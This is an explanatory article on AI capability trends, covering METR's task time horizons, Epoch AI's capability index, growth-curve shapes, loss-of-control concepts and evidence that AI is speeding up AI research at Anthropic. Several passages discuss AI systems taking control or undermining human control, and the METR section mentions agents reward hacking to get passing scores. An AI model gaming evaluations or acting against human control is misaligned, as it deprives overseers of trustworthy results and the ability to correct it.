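# AI capability trends and the handover of control to AI systems

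## What is being projected, and what it means to hand over control

A capability trend is the change over time in a measure of what the best artificial intelligence (AI) systems can do. Most of these measures come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks used to score systems. Many of these measures are rising, and several have risen faster since 2024. Some people conclude that AI systems will soon be as capable as humans and will end up controlling the firms, governments and other institutions that people now run. Others reject this conclusion for different, partly conflicting reasons.

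The idea that machines might take control is older than any of the data. In 1951 the mathematician Alan Turing gave a talk, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, on a BBC radio discussion programme. Muehlhauser's *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012), a timeline of early arguments, quotes Turing's prediction that machine thinking, once started, "would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers", and that people should expect the machines at some stage "to take control".

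In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, I. J. Good (1965), a mathematician who had worked with Turing, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that could far surpass any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good thought the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough" to tell them how to keep it under control. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, connects that passage to the present debate about AI systems that improve AI systems, and doubts that progress on tasks with checkable answers carries over to everything else that self-improvement would require.

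Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), argued in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960) that people can lose effective control of a machine that is faster than they are, even if it is no cleverer. They can still criticise what it does, but the criticism may arrive long after it is relevant. His example is a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner goes bankrupt making bottles he can't sell before he learns that production should have stopped six months earlier.

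These writers disagree about how control passes to machines. Turing wrote of machines taking control. In Good's *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), people give it away, and the problems of science and technology "will be handed over to machines". Wiener's factory owner keeps every legal right over the factory but finds out what is happening too late to use them.

### Three separate claims

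The present-day argument is that AI capability is growing at an accelerating rate, that this growth will continue until AI reaches human level, and that human-level systems will then hold control. A human-level system does nearly all cognitive work about as well as a skilled person.

Writers often conflate claims about growth in AI capability with claims about human-level AI. A well-known projection comes from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) by METR, a research group that tests AI models. The paper reports on the time horizon, which is the length of task an AI agent completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes skilled humans. The time horizon had doubled about every seven months for six years, and METR extrapolated that within five years agents would complete a large fraction of the software tasks that take people days or weeks. *The economic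 alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) extends a seven-month doubling time to 2030 and projects AI "roughly 5000 times more capable than GPT-4", OpenAI's 2023 model.

The arithmetic is correct, since a factor of 5000 is a little over twelve doublings, or about seven years at that pace. The meaning of "5000 times more capable" is much less clear, and the paper leaves open whether the trend applies to real-world tasks. Ord (2026) argues in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that even an infinite time horizon would show only perfect reliability on the kinds of task in the benchmark. The system might still lack other skills, such as continuing to learn from experience, and so fall short of a human.

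The claim about control is even further from the data. Test results don't show who may approve a loan, who owns the servers or who can switch a system off. Chess programs have outplayed the best humans for about two decades but have no power outside the game. Chess is a narrow skill, and a system that could plan, persuade and write software as well as a skilled person might gain power that a chess program cannot, but that argument depends on further assumptions about what the system would try to do and what people would let it do. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) separates measuring what an AI system is able to do to escape control from measuring how often and why it does so.

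A loss of control also does not require human-level AI. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that people can lose control without any AI gaining it. In one example, software that selects online content shapes what users believe about the world and so what they can respond to. Such software is far less capable than a skilled person. High capability is therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for control, and a steeper capability trend, however well measured, does not by itself establish who will be in charge.

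### The shapes of growth

Four curves come up repeatedly in the debate. Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, shows that three of them follow from one rule. The measure of capability, A, grows at a rate of k × A^r, where k is a constant.

If r is 0, the amount added each year is constant, and growth is linear. If r is 1, the amount added is proportional to A, and growth is exponential. Exponential growth has a constant doubling time D, so after t years A is its starting value times 2^(t/D). If r is greater than 1, the amount added rises more than proportionally with A, and A follows a hyperbolic curve, which would reach infinity at a finite date.

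The remaining curve, the logistic, adds a term to exponential growth that slows it as A rises. A grows at the rate kA − kA²/K, where K is a ceiling. While A is small, the second term hardly matters and the curve looks exponential. As A approaches K, the two terms nearly cancel and growth slows toward zero, which gives the curve its S shape.

The table compares an example of each. All four start at 1 and reach 2 after two years.

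| Curve | Value after t years | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1 + t/2 | 2 | 2.5 | 3 | 5 |
| Exponential, doubling every 2 years | 2^(t/2) | 2 | 2.8 | 4 | 16 |
| Logistic, ceiling of 10 | 10 / (1 + 9 × (2/3)^t) | 2 | 2.7 | 3.6 | 7.4 |
| Hyperbolic | 1 / (1 − t/4) | 2 | 4 | infinite | no value |

In year 3 the logistic and the exponential differ by less than 4%, which is well within the error of most AI measurements. By year 8 the exponential is more than double the logistic. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives this as a reason for not fitting a logistic curve to data that show no slowing, because tiny differences in the early points produce very different ceilings. For the same reason, early points that fit an exponential well do not rule out a ceiling.

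The doubling times in the hyperbolic row, two years, then one, then half a year, come from a toy model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, which Ord retells. In the model, computers do the research that makes computers faster, so each doubling of speed takes half as long as the last, and speed becomes infinite after four years. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this literally. The model stops matching reality at some point before the four years are up, and it is more useful to ask how fast computers will be by then.

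"Accelerating" can describe two of these shapes. Under steady exponential growth, the yearly gains keep getting bigger, so the curve looks as if it is accelerating on an ordinary chart, even though the doubling time stays the same. In the strict sense, progress accelerates only when the rate of progress itself rises, which for a quantity of this kind means that the doubling time shrinks.

A logarithmic chart helps distinguish exponential growth from faster or slower growth. Each equal step up its vertical axis multiplies the value by the same factor, so the marks might read 1, 2, 4, 8 instead of 1, 2, 3, 4. On those marks, exponential growth rises one step every doubling time and forms a straight line, which readers can mistake for modest progress. An upward bend is a sign that the growth rate itself is increasing, while a logistic curve gradually flattens.

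METR's figures support both readings. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) puts the doubling time of the time horizon at 196 days for the whole period since 2019, 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. These correspond to yearly growth factors of about 3.6, 7 and 17. An older set of test tasks gives 165 and 109 days for the two later periods, so both sets show acceleration, but its size depends considerably on the choice of tasks. Three estimates are also too few to tell whether the doubling time keeps shrinking or changed once and then stayed constant. Even if it keeps shrinking, growth need not be hyperbolic. Ord's example is a measure that grows by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, which outgrows every exponential but never reaches infinity at a finite date.

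A claim that AI is accelerating also needs to name the scale used to measure progress. Chess ratings use the Elo scale, on which 400 points correspond to a tenfold change in the odds of winning. A program that gains 100 points a year is improving linearly in Elo, while its odds against a fixed opponent grow exponentially, by about 78% a year. As Ord points out, both descriptions are correct, and overall measures of AI progress have the same problem. For instance, the research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index, which rates models in points, so acceleration on that index means gaining more points per year.

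AI's inputs are easier to project than its abilities. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a paper mostly by Google DeepMind researchers, estimates that effective compute grows about tenfold a year. Effective compute is computing power adjusted for better algorithms. The estimate multiplies yearly gains of 1.5-fold from hardware, 2.5-fold from investment and 3-fold from algorithms, then rounds down. Whether capability then grows exponentially or only linearly depends on how much each further tenfold increase adds to it, and the paper says that nobody can answer this definitively.

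### Handover and takeover

In a handover, people choose to give decisions to AI systems, all at once or step by step. In a takeover, AI systems seize control. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an expert review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, makes a similar distinction between "passive" and "active" loss of control. In passive loss of control, people delegate important decisions to systems that are too opaque, complex or fast to oversee, or they trust the systems so much that they stop overseeing them. In active loss of control, AI systems behave in ways that undermine human control.

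Under the report's criterion, a handover becomes a loss of control only when there is no clear path back. A hospital that lets software schedule its operating theatres, but can go back to human schedulers next month, has delegated a task.

Some official wording fits takeover better than handover. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, as quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), refers to humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. On a literal reading, a bank that could shut down its lending model but never would, because its competitors all use one, has not lost control. Research also leans toward takeover. The *International AI Safety Report* found that unintended active scenarios had received the largest share of researchers' attention. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from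 Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) attributes passive loss of control to competitive pressure and strong trust, but reviews only AI systems that seek power.

### Formal authority and effective control

The bank's position has a counterpart in the economics of organisations. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. Shareholders have formal authority over a board of directors but often little control over it.

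Suppose a manager must approve or reject 200 insurance claims a day. Software recommends a decision on each, and she has time to study only ten. She may overrule any recommendation and she signs every decision, but the software determines the result for the other 190 claims.

This is sensible in Aghion and Tirole's model, where a superior and a subordinate each try to find out which project is best. A superior who learns the answer picks her favourite and gains the full benefit, B. If she learns nothing, she does best to accept the subordinate's proposal, because it is likely to be better than her own blind guess. If the subordinate finds a good project with probability q, and it gives the superior on average a share a of the full benefit, accepting the proposal is worth q × a × B to her. Becoming informed is therefore worth an extra B × (1 − qa), not counting the time it takes her.

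Aghion and Tirole wrote about human subordinates, but their formula also applies to the manager and her software. An informed check is worth 75% of B when q and a are both 0.5, but only about 10% when both are 0.95. As the software improves, the manager has less reason to check its work, and effective control moves to the software even though nobody has changed the rules. This is one way rising capability can shift control, and it can happen long before software reaches human level.

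She is also better off for it, as long as a really is high. The danger is that she is wrong about a and checks too rarely to find out.

In the model, overload and urgency both shift real authority to subordinates, and AI systems that work faster than their supervisors create plenty of both. Wiener had compared the result to ancient slavery in 1960. He thought a clever Greek philosopher enslaved to a less intelligent Roman must often have controlled his master's actions rather than obeyed his wishes.

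### Where the disagreement lies

People hold four views, depending on which parts of the argument they accept. Some project the measured trends to human-level systems within years and expect those systems to end up in control. Sceptics hold that nobody can safely extend such curves. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026), for example, fits a logistic curve to METR's data and finds that its steepest point has already passed. A third group thinks the main issue is the pressure on firms and states to delegate, which exists at almost any pace of progress because AI makes decisions cheaper and faster. The result could be gradual disempowerment, in which humans lose influence through many small replacements of people by AI. A fourth group thinks people will keep control even of very capable systems, because they can choose which decisions to delegate and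 can take them back.

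## The case from measured trends

Forecasters who expect human-level AI within a few years usually start from two measures, METR's time horizon and the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). They argue that both kept rising while companies changed how they build AI, that both began rising faster around 2024, and that neither has slowed since. They say their conclusion doesn't depend on the speed-up. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd expects something like artificial general intelligence (roughly human-level AI) in three to four years if the trends merely continue, and says an acceleration could bring it in one to two.

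### How METR computes a time horizon

A percentage score on a fixed test stops being informative once models approach 100%. METR instead uses human working time, which has no upper limit.

To measure how long tasks take people, METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average. It generally gives them the same instructions and tools as the AI agents. The tasks are self-contained, and a program can score the results. The human time for a task is usually the geometric mean of the successful attempts, so attempts of one hour and four hours give two hours.

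METR then connects each model to software that lets it use tools and work through many steps, and runs it six times on every task. Reviewers look for reward hacking, in which an agent gets a passing score without doing the task as intended, and rescore the runs where they find it.

The next step is to fit a curve that relates success to human time. It has the form

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

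where t is the human time for the task, β sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the 50% time horizon. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and the predicted success rate is one half, so the horizon can be read straight off the curve.

Suppose h is two hours and β is 0.6. The model should then succeed 35% of the time on a four-hour task, which is one doubling longer than the horizon, and 77% of the time on a half-hour task, which is two doublings shorter. Its 80% horizon is 24 minutes.

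This is a logistic curve, but it describes one model's success on tasks of different lengths, not progress over time.

The horizon measures the difficulty of a task, and agents are usually several times faster than people at the tasks they can complete. A two-hour horizon also doesn't mean that an agent has an even chance on every two-hour task. METR estimated GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes. Among tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

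A typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a new fault that only someone who remembers the earlier attempts can understand. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems, by contrast, don't make a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each solve one and finish in an hour.

### From seven months to about four

When METR published the method in March 2025, the best models succeeded almost every time on tasks that took people less than four minutes, and less than 10% of the time on tasks that took people more than about four hours. Their 50% horizon was around an hour. An exponential with the seven-month doubling time fitted the data much better than a straight line or a hyperbolic curve. A separate set of real programming tasks, SWE-bench Verified, gave a doubling time of under three months. METR suspected that part of the difference came from how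 the benchmark's makers had estimated the time people would need.

The 131-day doubling time since 2023 (95% interval 107 to 161 days) comes from the January 2026 revision. For that revision, METR enlarged its set from 170 to 228 tasks and raised the number that take people eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. The new tasks lowered the estimates for two early versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%, which made the trend between them steeper. The long tasks are the weak point because METR had timed people on only five of the 31 and estimated the times for the rest. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that METR's fit was about 129 days as of October 2026, with an interval of 104 to 158.

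Even the larger set of tasks soon became too easy to measure newer models reliably. METR's estimate for Claude Mythos Preview, which the AI company Anthropic announced in April 2026, is at least 16 hours, with a 95% interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks. When a model solves nearly all of them, there are few failures from which to estimate the task length at which its success rate would fall to half.

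In November 2026 METR released an update with much longer and more open-ended tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by the news site The Information that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week. In the same report, The Information put the doubling time at 3.6 months.

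Forecasts made from the slower trend have so far been too low. In March 2025 METR expected agents to handle a wide range of week-long tasks within two to four years if the trend of the previous six years continued. A work-week horizon on software tasks arrived after about 20 months, though "a wide range" of tasks is a broader standard than METR's test set. Cotra (2026) describes a similar miss in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. In January 2026 she guessed that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with a 20% chance that it would exceed about 40 hours, or one work week. Seven weeks later, when Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, she called her forecasts "much too conservative".

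### How much the measurement errors matter

Forecasters can tolerate large errors in the horizon itself. If every estimate were ten times too long, correcting them would lower the line on a logarithmic chart without changing its slope, and every milestone would arrive 3.3 doublings later. METR puts that delay at about two years for a seven-month doubling time. For a 129-day doubling time, it is about 14 months.

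An independent reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), supports this. It allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans, including tasks that no human tester completed, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But counting failed human attempts raised the horizons themselves by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the spread between testers would change them by a factor of 2.3.

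Errors that grow with task length matter more, because they change the slope of the trend. Stronger testers may have worked on the harder tasks, though ErnestScribbler could not check this. If they did, the recorded times for long tasks are too short, and true growth is faster than METR's estimate. Reward hacking, by contrast, makes growth look faster than it is. According to Metavert, reviewers rejected at least 16% of the apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) finds that most reasonable changes to the fitting method lower the 50% horizons of recent models, while often raising their 80% horizons.

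The time-horizon scale could also make AI progress appear to accelerate when it hasn't. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted results for 228 tasks and 26 AI models without assuming that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Among tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly any harder for AI. Raising a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 therefore took much less improvement than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

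The easy stretch does not appear to undermine the case, because growth was faster after models had left it. In METR's revised estimates, the horizon rose from 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, doubling about every 174 days. It then rose to 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, doubling every 113 days. Correcting for the easy stretch therefore makes the recent speed-up look larger. The comparison uses only three models, and each estimate has a wide interval.

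### Putting many benchmarks on one scale

The time horizon covers a narrow set of skills. The ECI draws on far more tests, but it has to account for how briefly each one is useful. A benchmark can't separate two strong models if it is so easy that both score near 100%, or two weak models if it is so hard that both score near zero.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) places about 40 benchmarks and 200 models on one scale. It assigns each model a capability (θ), and each benchmark a difficulty (b) and a slope (a), which sets how quickly scores rise as models improve. The expected score follows an S-curve, a simple version of which is 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))). A computer searches for the values that best reproduce all the known scores together.

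Two models that share no test can still be compared through a third model that took both tests. In an invented example, two benchmarks each have a slope of 0.2, and the easy one has a difficulty of 130. Model A takes only the easy benchmark and scores 50%, so its capability is 130. Model B takes both. It scores 88% on the easy one, which puts its capability at 140, and 12% on the hard one, which puts that benchmark's difficulty at 150. Model C takes only the hard benchmark and scores 50%, so its capability is 150, which is 20 points higher than A's.

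Epoch AI sets the actual ECI scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. In the simple version above, each extra point multiplies a model's odds of success on a given benchmark by a constant. A linear rise in ECI points therefore means exponential growth in those odds, as with chess ratings.

Ho and colleagues acknowledge that a single number oversimplifies a model's capability, and that developers can tune models to do well on particular benchmarks without improving them in general. They designed the method partly to warn when progress speeds up, and in simulated data it reliably detected a doubling of the pace within two to three months.

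Epoch AI fits two straight lines to the index, one for reasoning models and one for non-reasoning models. Reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before answering, first appeared in September 2024 with OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini. The best score among them has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year among non-reasoning models.

In November 2026 Epoch AI's newsletter, *The Epoch Brief*, reported a record index score of 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, five points above the previous best. Epoch AI's trend line, fitted to data from before September, gives 168 for that week, with a 90% interval of 164.5 to 174.1. The new model was therefore about five months ahead of the trend and just inside the interval. Part of the jump was a return to the trend, because no model in Epoch AI's data had set a record between early June and mid-August, when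 the best score was two points below the line. Hong (2026) notes in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that GPT-6.2 Astra is now tied for first on the index, which makes a fluke in one company's model less likely.

Even a real jump may not repeat. Todd suggested that an earlier jump by Claude Mythos Preview, on Anthropic's own version of the index, might have happened because the company put an unusually large amount of computing power into one training run. That would bring later gains forward, and the company can't keep increasing its spending at that rate.

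### Epoch's test for acceleration

People easily see bends in noisy charts. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared how accurately eight curves forecast the data, rather than judging the trend by eye.

The researchers used four measures of capability. The first was the ECI. The second was the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, which rises in a straight line when the time horizon grows at a steady exponential rate. They built the third from mathematics benchmarks ranging from competition problems to the much harder FrontierMath. The fourth came from WeirdML V2, which tests whether models can write working machine-learning code in five attempts without outside tools.

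The table lists the candidates, where y is the score and t is time.

| Curve | Formula | Pace of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Single line | a + bt | constant |
| Reasoning split | separate lines for reasoning models and all others | constant on each line, with a jump and a new slope |
| Piecewise line | one line, with at most one bend | constant, or changes once |
| Log-augmented line | a + t(b + c ln t) | rises slowly |
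| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | rises by equal amounts each year |
| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 | keeps rising |
| Exponential | a + be^(ct) | rises by a constant percentage |
| Hyperbolic | a + b/(t₀ − t) | becomes infinite at t₀ |

A flexible curve can match past data closely and still predict badly, so the researchers fitted each curve to the early AI models only and measured its error on later ones. They then added one more observation, refitted the curves and repeated the test. They had decided in advance to judge the curves mainly on the six months after each cutoff.

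They also prepared the data in four ways, such as using only record-setting models or only the main numbered releases of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. To test whether the top-ranked curve's lead depended on a single data point, they removed observations and checked whether another curve overtook it. The main conclusions held in all of these checks.

Three of the four measures, all except WeirdML, showed strong evidence of acceleration since 2023. Across those three, separate trends for reasoning models and other models fit the data best. Reasoning models started from a higher level and then improved two to three times as fast as other models.

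Two straight lines with a break between them describe a change from one steady pace to a faster one. For the time horizon, that means exponential growth with a shorter doubling time. It doesn't require a curve that keeps steepening, let alone one that reaches infinity. However, several steepening curves also did well on individual measures, and Epoch AI concludes that the data can't determine a precise growth rate. The winning curve also requires someone to label the reasoning models, so it can describe a past break but can't predict the next one.

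The cause is less certain than the speed-up. Around the time reasoning models appeared, companies also began using more computing power while models answer, and more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful results. An earlier analysis by Epoch AI dated the ECI's acceleration to April 2024, five months before the first reasoning models, and the acceleration in METR's measure to October 2024.

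The three measures that accelerated mostly cover programming and mathematics. Companies have worked hard on both, and both suit reinforcement learning because a computer can check the answers. Epoch AI cautions that skills whose results are harder to check may not have sped up. Some programming skills may not have either. WeirdML involves programming in a five-attempt format that recent training has not focused on, and a single line fitted its results best, which suggests no acceleration. But the benchmark has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so the test could easily have missed a change in the trend.

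Todd looks for confirmation in revenue, which is harder to game than a benchmark. The combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. These figures are better evidence of rapid growth than of acceleration, because much of the apparent acceleration comes from combining two companies that grow at different rates. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so total growth speeds up as Anthropic's share rises, even if neither company's own growth does.

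### Projecting to a working month and a working year

The projection needs a starting point, a doubling time and a target. From a starting point of 16-hour tasks in April 2026, reaching tasks of L hours takes log₂(L/16) doublings. That is 3.4 doublings for a working month of 167 hours and 7.0 for a working year of 2,000 hours.

| Doubling time | Working month | Working year |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months (trend since 2019) | spring 2028 | spring 2030 |
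| 129 days (trend since 2023) | mid-2027 | autumn 2028 |
| 3.6 months (reported in November 2026) | spring 2027 | spring 2028 |

One point on these paths, a 40-hour work week, is already in the past. It is 1.3 doublings from the start. The 129-day pace reaches it in late September 2026, and the seven-month pace in January 2027. The figure Faisal relays for GPT-6 Astra fits the faster pace better, although METR had changed its tasks in the meantime.

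The uncertain starting point affects the forecast less than the doubling time does. With a doubling time of 129 days, the interval of 8.5 to 55 hours for Claude Mythos Preview puts the date when the horizon reaches a working month between October 2026 and October 2027. October 2026 has already passed and the reported horizon is about a week, so 55 hours was probably too high. Changing the doubling time from 129 days to seven months moves the date when the horizon reaches a working year by 19 months.

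The dates also depend on the required success rate. Todd gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of 14 hours at 50% success but only one hour at 80%. That gap is 3.8 doublings, so models would reach any given horizon at 80% success about 16 months later than at 50% if the faster pace holds, and more than two years later at the slower pace. This assumes that the gap stays constant, which is plausible because METR finds very similar trends at the two levels. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon, which would take many more tasks to measure, including very short ones.

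Every date in the table assumes a fixed doubling time. If progress followed a logistic curve instead, the dates would be too early. Some forecasters think they are too late, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines one possible reason, that AI is already speeding up AI research.

Further doublings in task length could also get harder if long projects need skills that shorter ones don't. Todd reports a common view that each doubling gets easier, because an agent able to plan and correct its own errors over several weeks should be able to do so over several months. A reader replied that people don't develop this way. A junior programmer who reliably finishes features that take weeks is not yet able to direct a large software project for years.

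### How close a year-long horizon is to human-level ability

A horizon of a working year would be a major advance. An agent would succeed about half the time on self-contained software projects that take a skilled person a year, and would probably finish them much faster. Some of METR's human testers also fail the tasks, so a 50% success rate is better than it looks.

METR, however, describes a two-hour task as one that a new hire or freelancer could finish in two hours. Someone who already knows the project might need much less time. Real jobs also involve other people and goals that a program can't score, and agents did worse on METR's messier tasks.

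Most of the tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields but at different levels, and expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. A field whose horizon is a hundredth of software's is 6.6 doublings behind. If its horizon grows at the same rate, it will reach software's current level in a little over two years with a doubling time of 129 days, or just under four years with a doubling time of seven months. On that assumption, unevenness between fields delays human-level AI by years rather than decades. The assumption of equal growth is weakest for work whose results take a long time to check, because reinforcement learning is hardest to apply there.

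As part of its November update, METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR chose these tasks for their relevance to automating AI research, where someone has to decide which experiments are worth running before a program can check any results.

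## The case that AI research is speeding itself up

A trend line shows how fast AI has been improving, and a forecaster who has only the line can at best extend it. Recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, would be a reason to expect faster improvement. Each gain would help to produce the next, so the pace of progress would depend on how good AI already is. Good evidence of such a loop could justify projecting a curve that gets steeper.

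### When a feedback loop steepens the curve

A feedback loop can also slow down, because research gets harder as the easy discoveries run out. Suppose each round of progress makes AI research 20% faster, but each round takes 10% more work than the last. If the first round lasts 12 months, the second lasts 12 × 1.1 / 1.2 = 11 months and the third about 10. Every round is a twelfth shorter than the one before, so an unlimited number of rounds would fit into 12 years, much as in Solomonoff's toy model. If each round takes 30% more work instead, the first three rounds last 12, 13 and about 14 months, so progress slows even though AI is still improving itself.

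Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, breaks the loop into three links. Better AI supplies more research labour. More labour increases the total research effort, which also depends on computing power (compute) for experiments. More effort produces better AI. Davidson's key question is whether the whole loop is strong enough to keep accelerating when compute stays fixed.

Recursive self-improvement has no definite starting date. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) reserves the strong sense of the term for a period when people play a shrinking part in the research and the pace should keep rising through advances that would once have taken many years. A company can get a lot of help from AI before then.

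### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

Until November 2026, much of the public evidence on this question came from AI companies' reports about their own staff. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports eight times as much code per engineer per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years. Anthropic adds that the figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

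Staff surveys have problems too. In May, METR (2026) criticised the survey in Anthropic's February risk report for its small sample, coarse answer options and framing, and pointed out that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one. People also judge their own speed badly. In a trial in early 2025, METR (2026) found that AI tools slowed experienced developers down by 20%, although they believed the tools had made them about 20% faster. METR began a new experiment that August, but distrusts its results because many developers refused to take part if it meant working without AI, and they may well have been the ones AI helped most.

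METR then looked for better evidence inside Anthropic. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) summarises the work. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. The data covered unreleased models, but *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to those models or to Anthropic's systems. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

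The main measure was AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Todd thinks it probably contains more coding and agent tasks than Epoch AI's index, which depends more on advanced mathematics. If so, AECI is better for tracking the skills that could start a feedback loop, but worse for tracking other skills.

METR compared the pace since October 2025 with the pace from March 2024 to October 2025:

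| Estimate | Pace relative to the earlier period |
|---|---|
| AECI, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| AECI, across other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

Anthropic progressed at 1.9 times the old pace, making roughly as much progress in one year as two years had brought before. METR offers two explanations for why the figure is lower when all developers are included. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later gains, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

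METR guesses that AI caused most of the current speed-up, "perhaps" about 80%. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thinks factors other than AI probably contributed in late 2025. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own, but researchers at Anthropic described "signs of life" that suggested it might soon be able to.

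Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public, and it removed more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying the information could speed up other AI developers. METR could list the kinds of evidence it had seen, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks, but could not describe the evidence itself. It acknowledges that much of this material has several plausible interpretations. Outsiders can examine the scores behind the figure of 1.9, but they have to take the 80% largely on trust. The 80% matters more for a feedback loop, because a speed-up with some other cause is no reason to expect another speed-up.

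Anthropic's internal estimates were close to METR's. In a public report in August, the company described the speed-up from AI as significant but still less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the central estimate in the report's private version was just below two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary safety commitments, defines "dramatic acceleration" as progress at twice the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much, with AI as a plausible cause. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) concludes from METR's findings that Anthropic has already crossed that threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that its July models posed little risk of catastrophe,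 but finds it plausible that the models had crossed the early-warning threshold.

### One change of pace or a continuing rise

A single doubling of the pace would make the index's line steeper once, while a feedback loop strong enough for an intelligence explosion would keep making it steeper. The two are hard to tell apart with only one year of data after the line first steepens.

nostalgebraist (2024), in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a comment thread that was still running when METR's report appeared, offers an explanation without a loop. The 2024 acceleration in the Epoch Capabilities Index was mostly an acceleration of OpenAI's models, which roughly doubled their pace when reasoning models arrived. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025, when their pace also roughly doubled. Both changes could come from large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, which Anthropic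 may simply have adopted later. Nobody credits coding agents with the 2024 change, because the agents of that time were too weak.

The pattern across companies gives this explanation some support. If coding agents caused Anthropic's speed-up, we might have expected OpenAI to speed up a second time, but nostalgebraist finds only one change for each company. Google DeepMind's progress also fits poorly with the coding-agent explanation. Tadepalli (2026) points out in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* that the newest Gemini models have caught up on public benchmarks, although the company supposedly had weaker internal models to help with its research.

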